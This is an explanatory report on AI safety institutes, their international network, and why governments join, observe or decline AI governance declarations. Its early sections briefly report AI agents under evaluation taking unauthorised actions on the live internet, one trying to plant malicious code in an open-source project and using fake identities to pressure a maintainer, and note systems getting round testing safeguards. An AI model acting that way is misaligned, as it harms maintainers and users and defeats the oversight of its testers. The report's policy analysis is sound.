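# Which countries join international AI safety networks, and why some governments hold back

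## AI safety institutes and their international network

An AI safety institute is a publicly backed body that researches and tests the risks of advanced AI. The United Kingdom opened the first one in November 2023. A year later, ten such institutes and offices, nine national and one from the European Union, formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network), now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Several institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names. Governments have set up many other arrangements on AI, from summit declarations to a China-led international organisation. Some governments join almost every arrangement, some join only certain bodies, and many were never invited to join the Network.

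### What an institute does

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes a new body that would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic research on AI safety, and share information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. Its evaluations would thoroughly test what a system can do and how well its safeguards hold. The first priorities were help that a model might give to criminals or weapons makers, harm to society, weak safeguards, and abilities that could let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Ministers said government should do this work because companies were mostly testing their own products, with no common standard and with results that outsiders could not verify, and because tests that bear on national security need secret knowledge that only governments hold.

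The UK institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of machines and services on which testers measure whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack on its own. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, became the first to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, by routes the designers had not intended. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. The testers had switched off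 the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but is little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get the public versions to do.

Such tests also carry risks. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at AISI took unauthorised actions on the live internet (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. AISI had given the agent internet access without actively monitoring it. The institute found the problem itself, disclosed it and began changing its testing practices.

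AISI can warn about the Zero Energy result, but it cannot order the developer to act on it, as a regulator could if the law allowed. The UK government stated in 2023 that the institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model, and would not certify any system as safe. Wählisch points out that an institute therefore cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or hand over a model for further tests. Companies choose whether to grant access, so an institute that criticises a company too sharply may put its future access at risk. Companies can also mention government testing in their reports without disclosing what the testers found.

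*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the stated functions of the Network's founding members. Nearly all planned to do research, run tests and issue guidance. Only the European Union's AI Office also had a regulatory role, under the EU's AI Act.

A government can want an AI safety institute for reasons of competition as well as safety. The American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests Chinese models to see how far they trail American ones. To combine scores from many benchmarks, it uses a statistical method based on item response theory, which was first developed for psychological testing. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result of one such test, from April 2026.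 In July, CAISI (2026) assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as about level with an OpenAI model from December 2025.

### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The plan for an international network dates from the same time as the first institute. On 1 and 2 November 2023, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The countries included the United States, China, India, Israel, Kenya, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. The governments focused mainly on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and resolved to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on its safety. They did not say who would run such a network or what it would do.

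In the months that followed, the institutes worked mostly in pairs. CSIS lists an April 2024 memorandum of understanding between the United States and Britain, British partnerships with Canada and France, and a dialogue between the American institute and the EU's AI Office on building evaluation tools together.

The next summit, in Seoul, turned these pairs into a plan for a group. On 21 May 2024 leaders adopted the text that founded the Network, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The signatories were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They listed things that their institutes might do together:

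- share information about models, including their capabilities and limits
- monitor harms and safety incidents
- exchange evaluations and data sets, or create them jointly
- set up shared technical resources

They also declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". This wording was narrower than Bletchley's, and the group was smaller, with eleven signatories compared with 29. China and India had backed the Bletchley text but did not sign this one. The signatories gave no criteria for who counted as a key partner.

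The membership list changed again before the Network's launch. In September 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced the first members. They added Kenya, which had not signed in Seoul, and left out Germany and Italy, which had. CSIS notes the change but gives no reason for it.

The Network began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, at a meeting hosted by the US Departments of Commerce and State. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. AI developers, academics, civil society groups and scientists from non-member governments also attended, according to the launch fact sheet (2024) from NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute. The members brought results from a first joint test, in which several institutes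 evaluated the same model and compared their methods. They also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Government agencies and philanthropies committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, much of it from South Korea.

The network's ten members differed widely. Some institutes, including those of the United States and Japan, belonged to government agencies for standards or technology. South Korea placed its institute in a state-funded research organisation, and Singapore used a centre at Nanyang Technological University. Countries could join in 2024 without a finished institute. When CSIS surveyed the members just before the launch, Kenya and Australia had not yet said clearly whether they would create one.

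### How the Network works

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued a one-page mission statement at its launch, with four priority areas. Under research, the members plan to advance knowledge of the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share relevant results. Under testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, possibly through joint exercises and by exchanging results from domestic tests. Guidance covers shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test. Under inclusion, they plan to offer information and technical tools to countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

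None of this is binding. The members "plan" and "intend", and each of the four areas is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The mission statement contains no duty to share models or results, no voting rule, no budget, no penalty and no procedure for admitting or removing members. In 2024, CSIS described the arrangement as horizontal by default, with decisions made by consensus or by opting in, because the Seoul Statement did not address leadership or voting. A member that dislikes a project can leave it to the others. Membership therefore imposes little legal burden, and a government can hardly be staying out to avoid an obligation.

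The Network's leadership has also been light. The American institute was the first chair. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, Britain became Network Coordinator and the Network adopted its present name, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). Individual members lead specific projects. According to the Australian government, Singapore and Britain presented a joint test of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) at a meeting in Vancouver in 2025. Singapore had led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. Australia and Canada had led a research agenda on AI-generated content. The Australian account names representatives of the nine members other than Kenya, so membership does not guarantee attendance at every meeting.

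The members tend to meet alongside large machine-learning conferences, which researchers and companies already attend. They met alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vancouver, NeurIPS in San Diego, and ICML again in Seoul in July 2026. They also planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, although India, which has its own institute, is not a member of the Network.

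The Network mostly produces advice on evaluation methods. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026), the members agreed, among other things, that testers should decide the purpose of an evaluation before they begin, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, and check how systems perform in different languages and cultures. They had not settled how much testers should publish when the details could help someone misuse a model. Canada's institute later argued for openness about aims and methods, except for sensitive material such as data on chemical or biological weapons. By the Seoul meeting, the members had finished their first guidance document. It is meant mainly for independent evaluators outside government, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members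 plan further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

Members describe this work differently. British ministers present it as a way to build public trust so that people and businesses will adopt AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) gives the aims of American participation as promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. The two accounts are compatible because what the members produce together is technical. But a government outside the Network that reads the American account may well not see the Network as a neutral scientific forum.

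### Who has joined or left since 2024

The network's membership appears not to have changed since its founding, despite a change of government in Washington and changes to the network's name and leadership. The list AISI gave in July 2026 has the same ten names as the founding statement, and there seems to have been no announcement of a member joining or leaving between then and early December.

Germany is the most likely new member. Its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an institute, and the formal announcement came on 31 August. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, treat the decision as fulfilling what Germany had signed in Seoul two years earlier. The institute has begun as a "virtual" body that draws on staff from the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator, but it will have no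 regulatory powers itself. Germany is not yet a member of the international network of institutes in its own right, but its joint statements with Britain and France indicate that it intends the institute to join.

### What else a government can join

The Network is one of several ways for governments to cooperate on AI. Summit declarations are political statements that do not legally bind the governments that sign them. Recent examples are the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched in September 2026, and the Paris Call of November 2026. Treaties bind the states that ratify them, and the Council of Europe opened one on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. In July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World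 AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led intergovernmental body in Shanghai. Pax Silica, a coalition that the United States began in December 2025, deals with the security of AI and chip supply chains. India, Australia and eight other countries had signed a US-led declaration on the same subject by mid-November 2026, according to the news agency IANS in *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026).

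There are several competing explanations for why governments choose differently among these networks. The simplest is that the Network's founders picked its members, so most governments had no choice to make. Another is strategic competition, especially between the United States and China. Technical capacity may also matter, since few states can test frontier models. Members of the European Union may be content to let the EU represent them. Allies of the United States may join initiatives it leads, while elections in the United States or the United Kingdom can change which initiatives are available to join. Many developing countries may care more about access to the technology and an equal voice in its rules than about frontier risks. Governments with military plans for AI may avoid commitments that could later limit those plans.

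## What counts as joining, observing or declining

Testing these explanations requires knowing what each government did, but published lists of members and signatories name only the governments that agreed. A government missing from a list may have refused, but it may also have sent an expert without joining, let the European Union act for it, signed later, or never received an invitation. Unlike a refusal, a missing invitation is evidence about the organisers' motives rather than the government's.

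### Members, signatories and observers

A member belongs to a continuing group and can take part in its projects and decisions, while a signatory endorses a text and may have no further dealings with the other signatories. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement of Intent without becoming members of the Network, and Kenya became a member without signing. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI* described the plan at the time as one for existing institutes, and Kenya did not have one.

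Signatures also differ in how far they commit a country. Leaders backed the Call for Control in their own names. Most were heads of state or government, but those from Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were foreign ministers. Because the Call is not legally binding, a successor can ignore it without formally withdrawing.

Some governments help write a text and then do not sign it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), a study of countries mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, reports that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate and draft the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but that none of them had signed it by July 2025. They could have signed, because the convention is open to states outside the Council of Europe. A list of signatories would not show that these five governments took part.

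An observer attends or contributes without belonging. When the Network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, scientists from governments outside it joined the members' technical experts for two days. NIST expected them to contribute expertise on AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) and risk assessment. The ten members had already agreed the mission statement among themselves, and only they discussed the Network's governance, structure and meeting schedule. NIST did not name the visiting scientists' governments. Their attendance suggests some official interest in the subject, but a scientist at a technical meeting does not commit a government to anything, and these governments should not be counted as either members or refusers.

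### Blocs, refusals and governments that never had the choice

A bloc can join on behalf of governments that do not appear by name. The European Union and France are both members of the Network, but the other 26 EU countries, including Poland, have a place only through the EU. Eight EU governments signed the Call for Control at its launch, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Her signature did not make the other 19 governments signatories. Some of them may have thought it made their own unnecessary, and others may have disliked the text.

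An absence counts as a refusal only if there is evidence that the government could have signed and chose not to. Britain's decision at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 is a clear case. Around 60 countries, including China, signed the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (the 2025 Paris statement), but the United States and Britain did not, according to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025). The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) by the fact-checking charity Full Fact.

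Even then, the motive can be uncertain. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes both refusals to the words "inclusive and sustainable", but the British government gave a different reason.

A refusal may also be temporary, so one missing signature does not prove a settled policy. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but not the Seoul declaration six months later. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, notes that China did not rule out taking part in future. China then signed the Paris statement in 2025, within nine months of the Seoul summit.

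Many more governments never received an invitation, and their absence is no evidence of what they would have answered.

Some initiatives have no reliable list of participants, so it can be hard to tell which countries stayed out. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and around 40 states, mainly from the Global South, took part through workshops. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, China never published a complete list of these states.

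### What the Call for Control asks for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control on 21 September 2026, two days before the UN Security Council met to discuss AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders point to recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They insist that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and they make requests of three groups:

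- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should work together on common standards, tell one another about serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
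- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

Testing would become mandatory only if someone had the power to require it, and the leaders do not promise to pass such a law at home. The proposed institution does not exist, and the request is only to explore creating it. Still, the Call goes further than anything the Network has agreed. The Network's members exchange methods for evaluating models, whereas the Call raises the possibility of an international body that could help check whether states and companies keep to agreed standards. A government could be comfortable in the Network and still dislike the idea of such a body.

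Twenty countries and the European Commission backed the Call at its launch:

- eight EU countries: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- four other European countries: Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye
- eight countries elsewhere: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

The total depends on whether one counts leaders or countries. The Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), lists 22 leaders from 20 countries. The 22 include von der Leyen and both Finland's president and its prime minister. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article for the technology news site The Next Web, reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have signed overnight, but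 it is equally possible that the article counted Finland twice, since 22 names without von der Leyen's leave 21. The leaders kept the Call open for further endorsements, so the launch list is a minimum.

Stanciuc named the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as major AI powers that had not signed. Their absence did not necessarily mean refusal. In the same week, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan all signed the Paris Call, which cites the Call for Control among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it. These three governments had no general objection to declarations on the safety of frontier AI. They may have stayed off the September list because they disliked the proposal for a new international institution, which the Paris Call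 does not repeat, or because they preferred a text they had helped to write.

More governments may sign. Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027 and plans to follow up on the Call that year, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight Nordic and Baltic countries signed at the launch, and the other two, Sweden and Lithuania, will discuss the subject under Norway's chairmanship.

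### What the Paris Call adds

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, company executives, researchers and other experts, in Paris and by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out what they agreed. Unlike the Call for Control, it was signed by companies as well as governments, so some of the developers whose conduct it addresses made promises themselves.

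The first set of promises concerns evaluation. Governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from increasingly autonomous systems, including loss of human control. They agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They also recognise that the Network can help make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible across regions. Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone thereby endorsed a role for the Network, although none of them is a member, either directly or through the EU.

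Developers agree to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to support evaluation by qualified outsiders where appropriate. They also agree to build in ways to shut a model down, including during training and internal use. This matters because the public never sees a model at those stages. Governments recognise a need to clarify who is legally responsible for large-scale damage.

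The signatories also commit to early warning systems and to sharing information about incidents. Governments promise secure, confidential channels for employees and others to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

The signatories, as listed in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), are:

- nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
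- nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

Other reports gave different numbers. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on the same day as the Dutch list, counted six countries and ten companies. It included the Japanese developer Sakana AI but left out the governments of Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, so a reader who relied on it would wrongly conclude that these three countries had not signed. The Dutch list is the better authority on which governments signed, because the Netherlands is itself a signatory.

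The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign. It very probably had the opportunity, so not signing looks more like a decision than an oversight, though we can't tell the reason from his participation. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did sign. Google, Meta and China did not.

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, responded that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc observed that it contains no shared limits on risk. The text has no deadlines, no penalties and no body to check compliance. Companies commit to meeting safety standards that the competent national authorities have set or recognised, so a company in a country without such standards has little to comply with. Developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". On serious incidents, the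 signatories agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

Despite the criticism, the text has some value, because outsiders will be able to see whether the public repository appears and what evaluators publish in it. Checking the shutdown mechanisms will be harder, because the companies would have to give someone access. Because the text is weak, the burden of compliance is an unlikely reason for a government not to sign, as with the Network. Political objections, a wish to avoid setting a precedent, or the lack of an invitation are more plausible reasons.

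### Ten countries on six lists

The table compares ten countries across the Network and five declarations. The names for the ministers' statement at the Seoul summit come from Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, and those for the 2025 Paris statement come from the list the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published on the day. "Absent" means only that a country's name is missing. "EU only" means that the EU or the Commission's president took part but the country did not take part separately.

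| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | The Network, 2024 | 2025 Paris statement | Call for Control, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | signed | absent | absent | signed | absent | absent |
| United States | signed | signed | member | declined | absent | took part, did not sign |
| United Kingdom | signed | signed | member | declined | absent | signed |
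| Japan | signed | signed | member | signed | absent | signed |
| Israel | signed | signed | absent | absent | absent | absent |
| Poland | EU only | EU only | EU only | signed | EU only | absent |
| Kenya | signed | signed | member | signed | signed | absent |
| India | signed | signed | absent | signed | absent | absent |
| Singapore | signed | signed | member | signed | signed | absent |
| Brazil | signed | absent | absent | signed | absent | absent |

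Japan, Kenya and Singapore each appear on five of the six lists, though not the same five. China and Brazil have identical rows, but their reasons may have differed. China has frontier AI companies and a strategic rivalry with the United States, and it leads its own organisation, WAICO. Brazil differs on all three counts. Israel's total is as low as theirs, but it signed in Seoul and did not sign the 2025 Paris statement, whereas China and Brazil did the opposite.

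India is not in the Network and signed neither of the two 2026 declarations. But by mid-November it had signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chain security, so its absences do not reflect a general policy of avoiding joint statements or the United States.

Half of the Network's ten members backed the Call for Control at its launch: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and, through the Commission's president, the European Union. Four signed the Paris Call: Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom. Canada is the only member that signed both, and the only government on all six lists in the table. South Korea and the United States signed neither of the 2026 declarations. Stanciuc's article gives a shorter list of Paris signatories, which includes two Network members rather than four.

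Of the 20 countries that backed the Call for Control, four are members of the Network and eight have a place through the EU. The other eight are Bahrain, Iceland, Kazakhstan, Moldova, Norway, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. These eight governments want more international control over frontier AI but have no part in the main group of institutes that tests it, so a lack of concern about frontier risks is a poor explanation for their absence. This does not mean they tried to join, and some may lack an institute that could do the work.

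### Counting participation across the world

Most governments appear to take part in few or no international initiatives on AI governance. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI compared the participation of the 193 UN member states in seven recent initiatives. Seven states had taken part in all of them, 68 had taken part in some, and 118, mainly in the Global South, had taken part in none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports this count. It was published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, with contributions from Chinese and foreign researchers.

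The choice of initiatives shaped the result. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the advisory body's 2024 report, sampled initiatives outside the UN, including a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Only G7 countries could be party to that statement, so no more than seven states could have taken part in everything. The figure of 118 countries that took part in none is more informative, because some of the other initiatives reached well beyond the G7. But a country can be among the 118 and still take part in regional work on AI. The World Internet Conference itself describes a continental strategy from the African Union, a guide from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and declarations by Latin American governments.

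The other count comes from the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), which compares how ready countries are to handle AI risks. Six of the 40 countries it covers had signed all five of the international AI safety declarations and initiatives that its compilers considered most important. The index's six pillars are international cooperation, governance, institutions, regulation, research and the prevention of existential risk. According to a summary by ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, two research centres, one of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published the index in February 2025. Because of that date, the count includes neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call.

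The counts of six and seven are not comparable because the compilers looked at different countries and different texts. Neither count distinguishes governments that refused to join from those that were excluded. The World Internet Conference argues that rich countries dominate standard-setting, which raises the cost of taking part for others, and that developing countries carry burdens but have little influence over decisions. This may well be right, but its report was written to argue for a system centred on the UN, and the counts would look the same if many governments had not been interested.

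Counts of signatures also don't measure how much a government does after joining. For example, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint test, which examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, false statements about material supplied to it, and performance in several languages. A membership list counts these three members the same as the other seven.

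Ranking members by funding gives yet another order. At the San Francisco meeting, NIST listed public funding for research on AI-generated content from three members: the United States, Australia and South Korea. South Korea pledged the most, $7.2 million over four years, but it would score zero on a tally of the 2026 declarations.

Tallies of who has joined can miss cooperation between pairs of governments. Norway is outside the Network, but on 12 November 2026 it agreed with Britain, the Network's coordinator, to deepen cooperation on computing power, defence, AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Norway may gain more from this agreement than some members gain from the Network.

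A better measure would look at what governments can do together. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) partly does this. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. There were also clear gaps in joint exercises and in the exchange of risk information across borders. The Call for Control and the Paris Call both ask governments to share reports of serious incidents, which many of them may not yet be equipped to do.

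## Who is allowed to join

A network's membership depends on its founders' choices as well as the applicants'. The founders usually choose first, because their entry rule determines which governments can decide whether to join.

### Four rules of entry

Founders of international AI bodies have four main ways to decide who may join:

- Shared values: a government must already hold certain political commitments. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 14 states and the European Union launched in 2020, ties membership to human rights and democratic values.
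- Technical capability: a government must show that it can contribute to the work. CSIS proposed such a rule for the Network in 2024, under which applicants would have to demonstrate a minimum of expertise and capacity.
- Region: the African Union's AI strategy and the ASEAN guide are for the governments of those regions, and a government elsewhere cannot join however much it agrees with them.
- Openness to any state: all the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted its 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI.

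The G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, restrict membership but let outsiders endorse their AI texts. By 2024 the OECD's recommendation on AI had 47 adherents, including nine non-members, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The G7 drew up a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima Process, whose friends group had 54 member states, including Laos and Vietnam.

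Newer groups tend to start with a few like-minded governments, which then add partners case by case. The Network started the same way but has not yet added anyone.

### Why founders keep groups small or open them

In 2001 the political scientists Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal set out a theory of why founders of institutions choose one design over another. They assume governments design institutions deliberately, to suit the problem they want to solve. Their theory includes three conjectures about membership.

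If members would gain a lot by cheating on an agreement, founders should keep the group small, because cheating is harder to prevent in a large one. If governments are unsure what the others really want, founders should set demanding entry requirements, since only governments that value the group's aims will meet them. The World Trade Organization, for example, makes applicants bring their economic rules into line with its own before they join. But if the main difficulty is that members disagree over who gains most, founders should let more states in. A large group offers more possible trade-offs, and each member worries less about the gains of any one rival.

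Groups that set technical standards tend to have broad membership, because everyone benefits when more countries use the same standard and hardly anyone gains by breaking it.

Much of the Network's work resembles standard-setting. A shared way of describing evaluations, for example, becomes more useful with each country that adopts it. Other work requires more secrecy. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) distinguish information that institutes can share at little risk, such as testing software or a definition of an AI incident, from information they may want to withhold. The sensitive information includes details of a model's architecture, techniques for drawing out its hidden capabilities, and test results that bear on national security. One careless member could expose this material, which is a good reason to keep the group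 small.

The Network has so far published mostly low-risk material, yet its membership is as narrow as if it mainly handled secrets. The founders may have expected to exchange more sensitive material, or they may be doing so privately. They may also have invited governments they already worked with, since several of the institutes had agreements with each other before the Network existed. The theory is less helpful here because it explains what would suit the members' joint interests, not which ties they started with.

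Small groups find it easier to agree, but even a group of like-minded members can work badly. GPAI grew to 29 members and struggled with an uncertain budget, an unclear mandate and the dominance of France and Canada, before it moved closer to the OECD in 2024. Broad groups have more legitimacy but must negotiate with governments that dislike the project. Russia and Iran repeatedly tried to obstruct the talks on UNESCO's recommendation, and both have since signed the agreement that founded WAICO.

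### A study of fifteen AI bodies

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared entry rules across 15 international AI institutions and texts. Most of the team work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They finished their draft in June 2026, when WAICO was still a proposal.

For each case, they recorded the entry rule and placed the breadth of membership on a scale from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They also read its statement of purpose and scored how strongly it emphasised seven families of principles, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1. Five of these make up an index:

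orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a text leans towards rights and safety, and a positive score means it leans towards sovereignty and development. A separate formalisation score, out of five, gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The table shows nine of the 15 cases.

| Body or text | Entry rule | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
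|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | any state | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | region | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation | any state | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | any state | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| GPAI | shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| OECD AI principles | capability | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| The Network | shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
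| Council of Europe convention | shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a gap, because no existing organisation combines membership for any state, no test of values, and an agenda built around development. Only China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 came close (+1.5, with a breadth of 1.00), and that was a declaration rather than an organisation. In their account, Western-led groups accept a small membership to stay cohesive, while WAICO accepts vaguer shared commitments to gain more members.

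The position is less empty than Guey and colleagues suggest, because UNESCO's recommendation is also open to all and has a positive score, +1.0. They describe it as near the centre, yet they group the Network, which scores −1.0, with the bodies that favour rights and safety. Zero is not really the midpoint, because the formula adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0. UNESCO's recommendation could therefore reasonably be called balanced, but it is only half a point, the smallest step in the scoring, from China's 2023 initiative. The two differ in substance, since UNESCO's recommendation rests on human rights, but there is little sign of this in their scores.

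The choice of cases matters too. Guey and colleagues picked the bodies they considered most prominent from more than a hundred. They left out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership that works to narrow the digital divide. They argue that it is a technical agency rather than a general AI organisation, and they expect it would sit near the centre with the other UN bodies. Leaving it out is reasonable, but they did not score it to confirm that expectation. They published their data so that others can check the scores, and they acknowledge that they have not formally tested whether other coders would agree.

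### Does the Network test values?

The study's label for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is harder to defend. The study cites NIST's launch fact sheet, but neither the fact sheet nor the Network's mission statement requires members to hold particular values.

The best evidence for the label is the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), in which leaders called for international cooperation to protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights. They annexed the Network's founding statement to the declaration. But protecting and promoting those values was an aim for cooperation, not a condition of entry. Kenya joined the Network without signing the declaration, so signing it cannot have been a requirement.

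The founders may still have preferred democracies or allies without saying so, but an unwritten preference differs from a published test because applicants can't meet a condition that nobody has stated. "Club" would be a better label. Guey and colleagues use it for the Bletchley and Seoul summits and for a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies, although it is not one of the four entry rules they define.

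Relabelling the Network would weaken the paper's broader claim that Western-led bodies screen members by shared values. The paper classes only four of its eight Western and like-minded cases that way: GPAI, the Network, the Hiroshima Process and the Council of Europe convention. Without the Network, there would be three. All eight lean towards rights and safety whatever their entry rule, and the EU AI Act, which has a regional rule, leans furthest. The entry rule therefore explains little of the difference in orientation, and who leads the body seems to matter more.

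Some of the Network's other scores are also doubtful. Its breadth of 0.25 is the lowest of the 15, below even the G7's 0.30, although its members come from five continents. It scores zero on a separate scale for emphasis on development, yet the same fact sheet lists $3.8 million from USAID, then the American aid agency, for capacity building, research and the use of safe AI in partner countries. Its formalisation score of 3 seems too high, since the Network had no secretariat, budget or voting rules at its launch. The overall contrast with WAICO is large enough that correcting these scores would not change it.

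### Who actually joined WAICO

Guey and colleagues set out three expectations that readers could check once WAICO took shape: most members would be developing countries largely absent from Western-led bodies, countries could join without meeting any political condition, and few members would also belong to GPAI.

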